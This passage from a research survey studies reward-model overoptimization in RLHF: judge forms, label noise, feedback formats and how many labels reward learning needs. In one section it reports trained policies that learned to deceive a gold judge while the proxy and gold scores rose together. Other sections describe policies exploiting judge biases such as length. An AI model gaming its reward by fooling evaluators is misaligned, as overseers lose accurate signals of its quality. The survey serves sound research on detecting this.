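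With a 4B reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8B policy peaked near step 130, the 4B policy near step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed the KL divergence at the peak. Both findings could hold if a larger policy reaches the same KL divergence in fewer steps, but the KL values from these runs are too unreliable to test this. Some are negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be, and Raychev and colleagues could not fully reconstruct how the values had been processed, so the experiment has matched gold curves but no reliable KL values to plot them against.

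### Static accuracy and usefulness for training

A comparison of checkpoints from a single reasoning judge gave a similar result. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained a better policy than the 300-step one.

One possible reason is that the accuracy test used human-written stories, but the judge had to compare a policy's stories during training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference can matter. They used the same gold reward to label responses from an existing dataset and responses from the initial policy, then trained one proxy on each set.

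| Proxy's training responses | Accuracy on dataset responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| From the initial policy | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The first proxy would score 13 points higher on a standard test. In their experiments, proxies with that profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimization.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, even though mistakes affect training differently. Raychev and colleagues show that in DPO a wrong label changes the gradient of the loss by β∇Δ, where Δ is how far the policy has shifted its log-probabilities toward the better story of the pair, relative to a fixed reference policy, and β is a training constant. The size and direction of this change depend on the pair. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs. The first makes its mistakes at random, so they largely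 cancel out. The second is wrong whenever the worse story has a sentimental ending, so its mistakes all push the policy toward sentimental endings. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

A third possibility is that an accurate proxy separates the policy's outputs too little. Razin and colleagues proved that a proxy can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to all the policy's likely outputs. They confirmed this by shrinking the differences in a gold reward without changing its order. The resulting proxy was 100% accurate but raised gold reward much more slowly than proxies that were 59–66% accurate on the policy's responses. This can't explain the reversal in the story experiment, because online DPO uses only which response won.

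It can't affect best-of-n either, which depends only on the ranking of responses. Accuracy on a static benchmark should therefore predict best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) found this pattern. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark trained similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even for reward models with top scores.

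### Separating the judge's form from the feedback format

The story experiment changed the training method along with the judge's form, so it doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge easier to exploit. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final verdict, so the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that work on Reddit stories but fail on a policy's stories. Raychev and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis. Training an answer-only judge by reinforcement learning on the same verdicts would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method.

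*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the proxy's form more cleanly by using the same comparisons, loss function and language model for two kinds of proxy. One computes its reward from the model's internal representation of the response, and the other from how much training has raised the response's probability. The second kind relied more on particular words and was usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated test responses.

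The effect of feedback format can also depend on the judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check rubric criteria with either true-or-false verdicts or 0-to-10 ratings. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a 3-billion-parameter judge from another family, they did so in only three of eight. Results from just one of these judges would have been misleading about ratings in general.

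They also varied whether the judge wrote a critique. Having the judge give its verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, though many differences were small. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so any advantage over giving the verdict alone must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

A comparison of feedback formats should therefore either use one kind of proxy throughout or train both answer-only and reasoning proxies on every format. Using one kind takes fewer training runs but may be unfair to some formats. For example, a proxy that must answer without reasoning first may be unable to use what it learned from critiques. With both kinds, an experimenter can see whether critiques beat scores in answer-only proxies, in reasoning proxies or in both.

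### When the gold judge resembles the proxy

The gold judge in the story experiment was an answer-only Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to their original models' preferences when judging unfamiliar stories. If the answer-only proxies and the gold judge share those preferences, policies trained with answer-only proxies would get higher gold Elo even if their stories were no better.

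They had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the two kinds of policy at their gold peaks, on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to show which is better. The result is still informative about the size of the advantage:

| Setting (policy, judge) | Win rate implied by gold Elo | Win rate with the second judge |
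|---|---|---|
| 4B, 4B | 69% | 43% (17 of 40) |
| 4B, 14B | 82% | 63% (25 of 40) |

The advantage is much smaller under the second judge, although that judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model. The second judge was given different instructions and each pair in only one order, so resemblance to the gold judge may not fully explain the difference. Gold Elo also doesn't measure repetition between stories, because the gold judge compares one pair at a time. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

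A gold judge that reasons gave the opposite ranking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gold scores from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from a different family than the Qwen3 proxies. The agreement figures below measure how closely each proxy matched those scores on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect.

| Proxy | Agreement | Gold reward during training |
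|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4B, verdict reward only | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4B, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Static agreement again failed to predict the outcome. The format of the labels doesn't explain the conflict with the story experiment, since reasoning judges also did better when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with pairwise comparisons. A more likely explanation is that the successful reasoning judges had first imitated the gold judge's reasoning. Those in the story experiment had none to imitate and learned only from verdicts, and reasoning judges trained that way failed in this experiment too.

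The high gold scores were also misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of writing better answers. The proxies had probably acquired the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so outputs that fooled a proxy also fooled the gold judge. Because proxy and gold reward rose together, comparing them showed no overoptimization.

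A proxy can share errors with a gold model without imitating its reasoning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They used one reward model to choose the best of n outputs. Reward models with the same pretraining rated those choices significantly higher than reward models with different pretraining did. A gold model that shares its pretraining with the proxy would therefore make the proxy look more robust.

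A reward model's scores also depend on the model family it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

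### Testing for affinity

To test whether a gold reward favors proxies that resemble it, an experimenter could score the same policies with several gold judges:

1. Fine-tune four gold judges on the same human preferences: an answer-only and a reasoning judge from each of two model families.
2. Have each gold judge label the same pairs of stories. Train answer-only and reasoning proxies from both families on each set of labels, using the same training method for both forms.
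3. Optimize the same initial policy against every proxy, and save its stories at matched KL values.
4. Have all four gold judges compare the saved stories in both orders, including stories from policies whose proxies learned from another gold judge's labels.

Win rates are easier to use here than Elo, because each gold judge would have its own Elo scale. Suppose that policies trained by answer-only proxies beat those trained by reasoning proxies at these rates:

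| Gold judge | Answer-only policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| Answer-only | 67% |
| Reasoning | 47% |

The 20-point difference between the rows measures affinity of form, and the 57% average estimates the advantage that remains after balancing the two forms. If there were no affinity, the rows would match. The same calculation works for model families.

The comparison has to hold the policies fixed and change the judge, because otherwise differences in response quality can look like judge bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's responses. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen seemed to favor its own family by 16 points and Yi not at all. The difference arose because Qwen's responses were better and Yi's were worse. When they compared different judges' support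 for the same family's responses, both families received 7.6 points more from their own judge.

A first version needs no new training. The policies in the story experiment wrote stories every ten steps, and a reasoning judge from another family could compare the saved ones. People should also compare a sample, because judges from different families can share a weakness. For example, the outputs that deceived gpt-oss-120b also earned high scores from GPT-4.1.

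## Matching label noise across formats

A format can look robust in a simulation only because its labels contained fewer errors. Experimenters can easily cause this by accident, since they use a separate procedure to produce each kind of label. Whitfill and Slocum, for example, gave one training method exact score differences, which no human judge could supply. A fair test would give every format the same amount of noise, but "the same amount" can reasonably be defined in several ways, which produce different labels.

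### What equal noise could mean

One option is to add a random error to each output's gold reward and derive the labels for every format from the same noisy reward. A rating is the noisy reward rounded to the nearest grade, and a comparison label marks which of two outputs has the higher noisy reward. Metz and colleagues did much the same for ratings and comparisons in their control tasks.

Label noise could also be matched by giving each format the same rate of wrong labels. For comparisons, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows a standard protocol of swapping the winner and loser in a fixed share of pairs chosen at random. Ratings have no obvious equivalent because a rating can be slightly wrong. If judges' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and they round to whole points, about 62% of their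 ratings miss the true grade but only 13% miss it by more than one point. It isn't clear whether such ratings are noisier than comparisons in which a quarter of the winners are wrong.

The experimenter could instead measure how often people err in each format and copy those rates into the simulated labels, deliberately letting the noise differ between formats. This suits a developer deciding which format to collect from people. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the format itself would apply the same disturbance to every format.

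### From rating errors to comparison errors

Suppose each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two ratings then has an error with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The chance that the ratings put two outputs in the wrong order is

P(wrong order) = Φ(−gap / 1.41),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the gap is the true difference in reward. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, the chance of choosing the wrong winner is

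P(wrong winner) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × gap)),

where a larger β means a more reliable judge. The last column of the table shows a judge who errs at random 24% of the time.

| True gap | Ratings | Comparisons, β = 1 | Comparisons, β = 1.15 | Comparisons, β = 1.35 | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 45% | 44% | 43% | 24% |
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 24% | 21% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 24% |
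| 5 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 24% |

With β = 1.15, comparisons match the ratings at a gap of 1 but produce nearly twice as many errors at a gap of 3. With β = 1.35, they match at a gap of 3 but are more accurate than the ratings at a gap of 1. No value of β matches the ratings at both gaps, because the logistic function has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Random flips fit worst, since they make a judge as likely to prefer nonsense to a good answer as to confuse two similar answers.

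An experimenter could choose β so that both formats have the same average error rate over the pairs in the dataset. The error rates would no longer match if the gaps changed, for instance if a later round of labeling used outputs closer in quality.

The conversion is exact if comparison errors are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.41. This is the Thurstone model, which in effect derives each comparison from two noisy ratings, but people don't seem to compare things that way.

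### How often people err in each format

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to online workers, with 100 people per task. Some workers gave each item a number, and others picked the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in comparisons derived from scores |
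|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| People's ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors than ratings in every task. If people compared two items by scoring each one first, the error rates would be about equal. An experimenter who derives both formats from the same noisy reward would therefore make comparisons too noisy relative to ratings.

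The difference may be small for language-model outputs. Search relevance and taglines are probably the most similar tasks to judging text, and the gaps there were only 5 and 2 points. Neither task has correct answers, so their figures show how often participants disagreed with one another. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing between them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives scores and comparisons separate standard deviations, and notes that consistently generous or strict judges add further error to scores.

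Written critiques can also be wrong because people may not know why they made a choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between two AI responses and then justify each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. A simulated critic that always gives the true reasons for its verdict would not reproduce this kind of error.

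### A rationality coefficient for each format

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use their view of feedback as a choice from a set of options to describe the noise in many formats with a single formula. Each option stands for some behavior, and the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the behavior that c stands for, and the sum covers every option c′. The rationality coefficient β is zero for a judge who chooses at random and very large for one who almost always chooses the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The formula also covers less obvious feedback, such as switching off a robot. The person could have done nothing, so the choice shows that they preferred the robot to stop where it was.

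Jeon and colleagues let each format have its own β when they combine several formats. Giving all formats the same β would not equalize their noise, because noise also depends on the number of options. Suppose one possible summary has a reward of 3 and 1,000 others have a reward of 0. With β = 1, a judge comparing the best summary with one of the others chooses correctly 95% of the time, but a judge writing a demonstration produces the best summary 2% of the time.

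Researchers had often set β to 1 or some other constant for every format. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested the consequences in a simulated grid where each tile's color determined its reward. They inferred the reward from five demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops, then measured how much true reward a policy lost by optimizing the inferred reward.

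Overestimating the judge's reliability greatly increased this loss, while underestimating it did little harm. The paper's proof explains why. If a judge's mistake lowers the true reward by m, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βm) under the true reward. For m = 2, this limit is 0.14 with β = 1 but only 0.00005 with β = 5. A high β therefore makes a single mistake strong evidence against the true reward. If the judge makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of the labels for any β.

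To fit β, Ghosal and colleagues gave the judge a known reward, collected feedback on it, and chose the β that best explained that feedback. When the simulated judges followed the formula, the fitted values worked about as well as the true ones. Fitting also helped with some judges who did not follow the formula. On a scale where a random policy loses 1, the loss for demonstrators who both undervalued the future and focused on extreme rewards was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting did not help with demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

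They also collected feedback from seven people. Demonstrations were deliberately difficult. Participants had to steer at six moves per second and kept sliding if they didn't press a key. Fitting β significantly improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The largest benefit came when an algorithm chose which format to request next (p = 0.0001). These tests treat 35 trials from seven people as independent observations, so they probably overstate the certainty.

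The experiment scored a fully optimized policy on the true reward but did not show how that score changed during optimization. The learned reward also had the right form, a weight for each color, so it could not develop the unexpected errors of a neural reward model. For a flexible reward model trained only on comparisons, changing the assumed β mostly rescales the reward without changing the ranking. The choice of β matters more when a model learns from several formats, because the coefficients determine how much weight each format gets.

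### How noise changes the gold curve

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization with noiseless labels. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that whether a smaller simulation showed it could depend on label noise. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on comparisons from three sources: people, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose choices they flipped 25% of the time. Flipping labels at that rate is equivalent to replacing half of them with coin tosses.

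With human labels and with the noisy pool, the policies' win rates against a reference model rose and then fell as optimization increased. With the single GPT-4 prompt they kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did (65% against 66%). The clearest difference was consistency. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source:

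| Source of labels | Disagreement with the majority | Decline in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |
| Pool without flips | 26% | No (best-of-n only) |
| People | 35% | Yes |
| Pool with 25% flips | 43% | Yes |

The flips caused most of the simulated decline, and there was no decline at a flip rate of 17.5%. This doesn't establish that random error causes the decline with human labels. Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced a decline, and it made the simulated labels less consistent than people's. The noise also made the final PPO policy worse. When people judged the policies, the one trained on the noisy pool won 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the one trained on GPT-4's labels and 44% for the initial policy.

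Coste and colleagues used the same 25% in their noisy runs, citing human disagreement of about 25% or more. But if two annotators each err independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A 25% error rate therefore implies 37.5% disagreement, and 25% disagreement implies an error rate of only about 15%. Dubois and colleagues found no decline at 17.5%, so the choice between 15% and 25% could determine whether a simulation shows overoptimization.

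Coste and colleagues used noisy labels because, without noise, they had difficulty seeing a decline in gold reward under best-of-n, at least up to their limit of 8.4 nats. Some of their noiseless proxies did overoptimize, although the one with the highest validation loss did not. Noise therefore seems to bring the decline within the range of a short experiment, but the decline can occur without it. Averaging the scores of five proxies prevented overoptimization under best-of-n when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy. All five proxies were trained on the same mislabeled pairs, so averaging could not remove the errors they shared.

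Wu varied the flip rate from 0% to 50% and measured gold reward with a model trained on the unflipped labels. Flipping 10% of labels lowered a small proxy's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving at a flip rate of 16% for a proxy with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. Under best-of-64, or about 3.2 nats, gold reward improved less at higher flip rates and not at all at 50%, though every proxy's own score still rose with n.

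The same flip rate harmed the proxy more or less depending on which pairs were flipped. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the proxy learned almost nothing useful, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact. Reversing all the close pairs is harsher than human error, since real judges would be right about half the time on pairs they can't tell apart, but the result still shows that a single error rate describes noise poorly.

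Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which flips close pairs more often and made 33.6% of the labels wrong. They found the same scaling trend, though it seemed to need more comparisons to emerge. All these language-model experiments added noise only to comparisons, so none matched noise across two formats and plotted both gold curves against KL divergence.

### Errors that more labels don't remove

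Random errors are as likely to favor one kind of output as another, so they average out. If three judges each choose the wrong winner 25% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong 16% of the time. With nine judges, this falls to 5%. Systematic errors favor the same kind of output every time, so if all nine judges overvalue long answers, their majority vote will also favor long answers.

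Optimization can greatly enlarge a small systematic error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a preference that shifts from 50% to 53% depending on the rater's state while labeling. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this shift gives the favored feature a reward bonus of 0.12. Suppose the feature has no true value and appears in half of the initial policy's outputs. The optimal policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight τ multiplies each output's initial probability by exp(reward/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With τ = 0.05, the bonus multiplies the feature's odds by about 11, which raises its share of outputs from 50% to 92%.

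Human labels contain much larger preferences of this kind. In the data from Dubois and colleagues, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. PPO on human labels increased the average answer length from about 280 characters to 680. Some of the added length may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete, but the policy gets the same reward for length that adds nothing.

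A systematic error is harmless if the policy can't exploit it. For example, judges may favor whichever response they see first, but a policy doesn't control the order. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, errors of this type are equivalent to random flips. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), systematically shifting graded labels barely changed benchmark accuracy. Random errors did more damage. RewardBench accuracy was 80.4% when 25% of labels were random and 72.2% when 75% were. However, those tests involved no optimization, and a shift in the grading scale doesn't favor any particular feature of an answer.

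Real noise mixes several kinds of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The simulated judges in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which compare segments of behavior, sometimes choose at random, make mistakes, skip pairs or declare ties. They also give more weight to the end of each segment, a systematic error that a policy could exploit by behaving well only at the end.

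Two formats with equal random error can still pass on different amounts of the same bias. A judge's preference for long answers might decide close comparisons but be too weak to change a rating by a whole point. In a rubric check, it might matter only if some criteria reward extra content. An experimenter could test this by adding a small length bonus to the gold reward before producing the labels in each format, then scoring the policies with the original gold reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues built known biases into a rubric reward in a similar way, and an experimenter could add the same bias to ratings, comparisons and critiques.

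## Information per label and the label budget

Even without labeling errors, a ten-point rating can hold over three times as much information as a comparison, while a comparison requires the judge to read twice as many responses. Training one proxy on 3,000 comparisons and another on 3,000 ratings therefore matches the number of labels, but not the information they can hold or the reading they require. An experimenter has to decide what "the same budget" means before comparing gold curves.

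### How many bits a label can hold

A label with m possible values holds at most log₂ m bits. It reaches that maximum only if all the values are equally likely and the judge makes no errors.

| Label | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, or right-or-wrong verdict | 2 | 1.0 |
| Choice of the best of five responses | 5 | 2.3 |
| First wrong step in an eight-step solution, or none | 9 | 3.2 |
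| Ten-point rating | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ranking of five responses | 120 | 6.9 |
| Ten yes-or-no rubric checks | 1,024 | 10.0 |

In general, a ranking of k responses holds at most log₂ k! bits.

Real labels hold less information than their format allows. If a judge gives half of all responses an 8 and splits the rest evenly between 7 and 9, each rating holds 1.5 bits. Errors can remove even more information. A comparison that is randomly wrong 25% of the time holds at most 0.19 bits, so matching the information in one error-free comparison takes at least five of them.

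The information in a critique is hard to count because different wordings can convey the same thing, as "B misreports the vote" and "B gets the vote wrong" do about summary B. A better measure would count only information about the reward. Jeon and colleagues propose using such a measure to choose between formats, by requesting at each point the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. A comparison whose winner is already certain has a gain of zero, so a format's expected gain changes as labels accumulate. The calculation needs a probability for every possible label under every possible reward, which is feasible in the small grid worlds where they tested the idea but much harder for free text and a neural reward model.

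### What to hold equal

Shah and colleagues measured their online workers' time as well as their errors. Workers took a median of 105 seconds to compare a set of search results and 185 seconds to score the same results. For advertising taglines, the times were 251 and 342 seconds. If each item appeared in only one pair, each comparison took longer than each score but covered two items.

These times allow a rough conversion. Suppose one proxy learns from 3,000 comparisons of 6,000 different responses. The number of ten-point ratings that would match this budget depends on the unit:

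| What the experimenter holds equal | Matching number of ratings |
|---|---|
| Maximum bits | 900 |
| Labels | 3,000 |
| Annotator time, at the speeds for search results | 3,400 |
| Annotator time, at the speeds for taglines | 4,400 |
| Responses seen | 6,000 |

Comparing formats at equal time or cost suits a developer deciding what to collect from people. Comparing them at an equal number of responses better isolates the effect of the format, because both proxies can learn from the same texts. It also comes closer to equal cost when an AI model does the judging and most of the cost comes from generating responses.

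Exact scores from a gold model are at least as informative as noiseless comparisons of the same responses, because the scores determine the comparisons and processing data cannot add information (the data-processing inequality). Shah and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't apply to human labels, because people don't compare items by scoring each one first.

They also derived how accurately each format can estimate the quality of a fixed list of items. With d items and n labels, the mean squared error is proportional to d/n for both formats, so when both get the same number of labels, the better format depends on the noise and not on how many labels there are. The theory doesn't give the noise level at which the two formats are equally accurate, because the upper limit on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower limit. The analysis also doesn't cover new responses,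 which a reward model has to judge.

A label budget can also be counted in judge queries. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained simulated robot arms using a vision-language model's judgments of images. In preliminary runs, the ranking method made one query per round and a pairwise method made four. A ranking of five images implies ten pairs, so at that length the ranking method used a quarter as many queries but produced two and a half times as many pairs. In each of three tasks, at least one ranking length from three to five was competitive with the pairwise methods or better. However, picking the best of three lengths gives rankings three chances to do well.

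### Rankings and choices among several responses

The number of pairs a ranking implies overstates how much information it contains, because some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. A ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairs but contains at most 18.5 bits of information.

The usual model of rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends the Bradley-Terry model. It treats a ranking as if the judge repeatedly picked the best remaining response. At each step, the probability of picking a response is exp(its reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over the remaining responses. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the judge ranks them in that order with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%.

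Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analyzed two ways to learn from such rankings in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). One fits the full formula, and the other splits each ranking into all its pairs and treats them as independent, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Both converge on the true reward if it is a weighted sum of known features, but the full formula makes smaller errors once there is enough data. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, its advantage was larger for rankings of nine options than for rankings of four. People may not be able to rank that many options reliably, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to offer no more than seven.

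Their guarantees did not improve with longer rankings. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the first one that does. Their algorithm chooses which responses the judge should rank, favoring those whose rewards are most uncertain. After T rankings of k responses, the reward lost by following the learned policy is at most proportional to

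d / √(kT),

where d is the number of features in the reward. Since kT is the total number of responses ranked, the result supports matching rankings by responses seen. By this measure, 1,000 rankings of eight responses are worth 4,000 comparisons. Their lower limit on the loss, d/(k√T), leaves room for rankings to be worth more. In their experiments, splitting rankings into pairs worked better than fitting the full formula, unlike in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues. The value of a ranking therefore depends on the training method as well.

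More bits per label don't guarantee faster learning. Choosing the best of 16 responses provides up to 4 bits, but *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that, in the worst case, finding a near-best item takes as many best-of-16 choices as pairwise comparisons. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for ranking a whole list.

Winner-only labels are at a greater disadvantage when low-ranked items matter as much as high-ranked ones. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) proved in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* that the number of winner-only labels needed grows in proportion to 1/P, where P is the winning probability of the item least likely to win. If that item wins 1% of the time, the factor is 100. The number of full rankings needed does not depend on this factor. This could matter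 for overoptimization, because a proxy trained with little information about poor responses may overrate some of them.

In a small experiment with a simulated car and a lunar lander, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that ranking three options was as effective for learning the reward as picking the best of five. The bit count was a better predictor here, since the two formats have similar maximums of 2.6 bits per ranking and 2.3 bits per choice.

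### Pairs from best-of-N sampling

Developers often create comparisons by sampling N responses, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied how N affects the reward model.

A larger N widens the reward gaps that the proxy learns, which makes the correct order easier to learn from few labels. Suppose the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected response is a separate random draw, and let u be a response's position in the initial policy's ranking, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The chosen response has density N·u^(N−1), so minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives a reward of (N−1) log u plus a constant. The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is then 0.6 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16.

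But a larger N also concentrates the data on comparisons with the best responses, leaving few comparisons between middling ones. In a synthetic test, larger values of N gave higher accuracy with few pairs, but N = 2 matched or beat them from 8,192 pairs onward. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points.

On real prompts, with an existing reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs from N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from N = 2. Which dataset was cheaper depends on the unit:

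| Unit | 2,048 pairs, N = 16 | 8,192 pairs, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses generated | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Comparisons needed to find each winner | 30,720 | 8,192 |
| Maximum bits in the judge's choices | 8,192 | 8,192 |

(Pukdee and colleagues put the cost of finding the best of N at log₂ N comparisons or fewer. That is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons.)

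The two datasets contain the same number of bits, but a single match could easily be a coincidence. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the bottleneck, but they measured only static accuracy. The best of 16 responses comes from a distribution 1.8 nats from the initial policy, so these pairs might also make a proxy more reliable under mild optimization. Testing this would require a gold curve.

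### How peak gold reward grows with comparisons

The law that Aouad and colleagues derived is that the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the initial policy.

The theory imagines a large pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool usable. The experimenter picks M pairs to label without knowing any rewards, and the initial policy also chooses without knowing them. The expected gain is then at most

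σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part is the limit that Mroueh derived. The M part has a short proof.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels reveal nothing about the others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
2. At best, the policy knows the exact reward of every labeled response and picks the highest one that is usable. On average, 2pM of them are usable.
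3. Let Z be the gain from that choice, or zero if no labeled response beats the average. For any t > 0, the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2), because the exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials.
4. Taking logarithms shows that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can approach this ceiling by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which uses at most M comparisons. Noiseless labels then reveal the full ranking. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins is nearly as good when there are enough responses. For large budgets, this method's gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

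With p = 1 and K large enough not to matter, 3,000 comparisons give a ceiling of about 4.2 standard deviations, and 30,000 give about 4.7. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the ceiling by only 12%. The KL divergence the data can support rises from 8.7 to 11 nats.

To test the law with their 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and trained proxies of three sizes. They then applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the peak gold reward for each M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, they fitted a straight line to the peaks using four functions of M:

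| Function | R² (1 is a perfect fit) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out the last two. A statistical test couldn't separate the first two for this proxy, but it favored √log M for the larger proxies. Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the samples that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave similar results.

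In the runs with 33.6% of the labels wrong, the fit was looser, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fitted slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy. (The abstract's range of 97% to 99% covers only the noiseless runs.)

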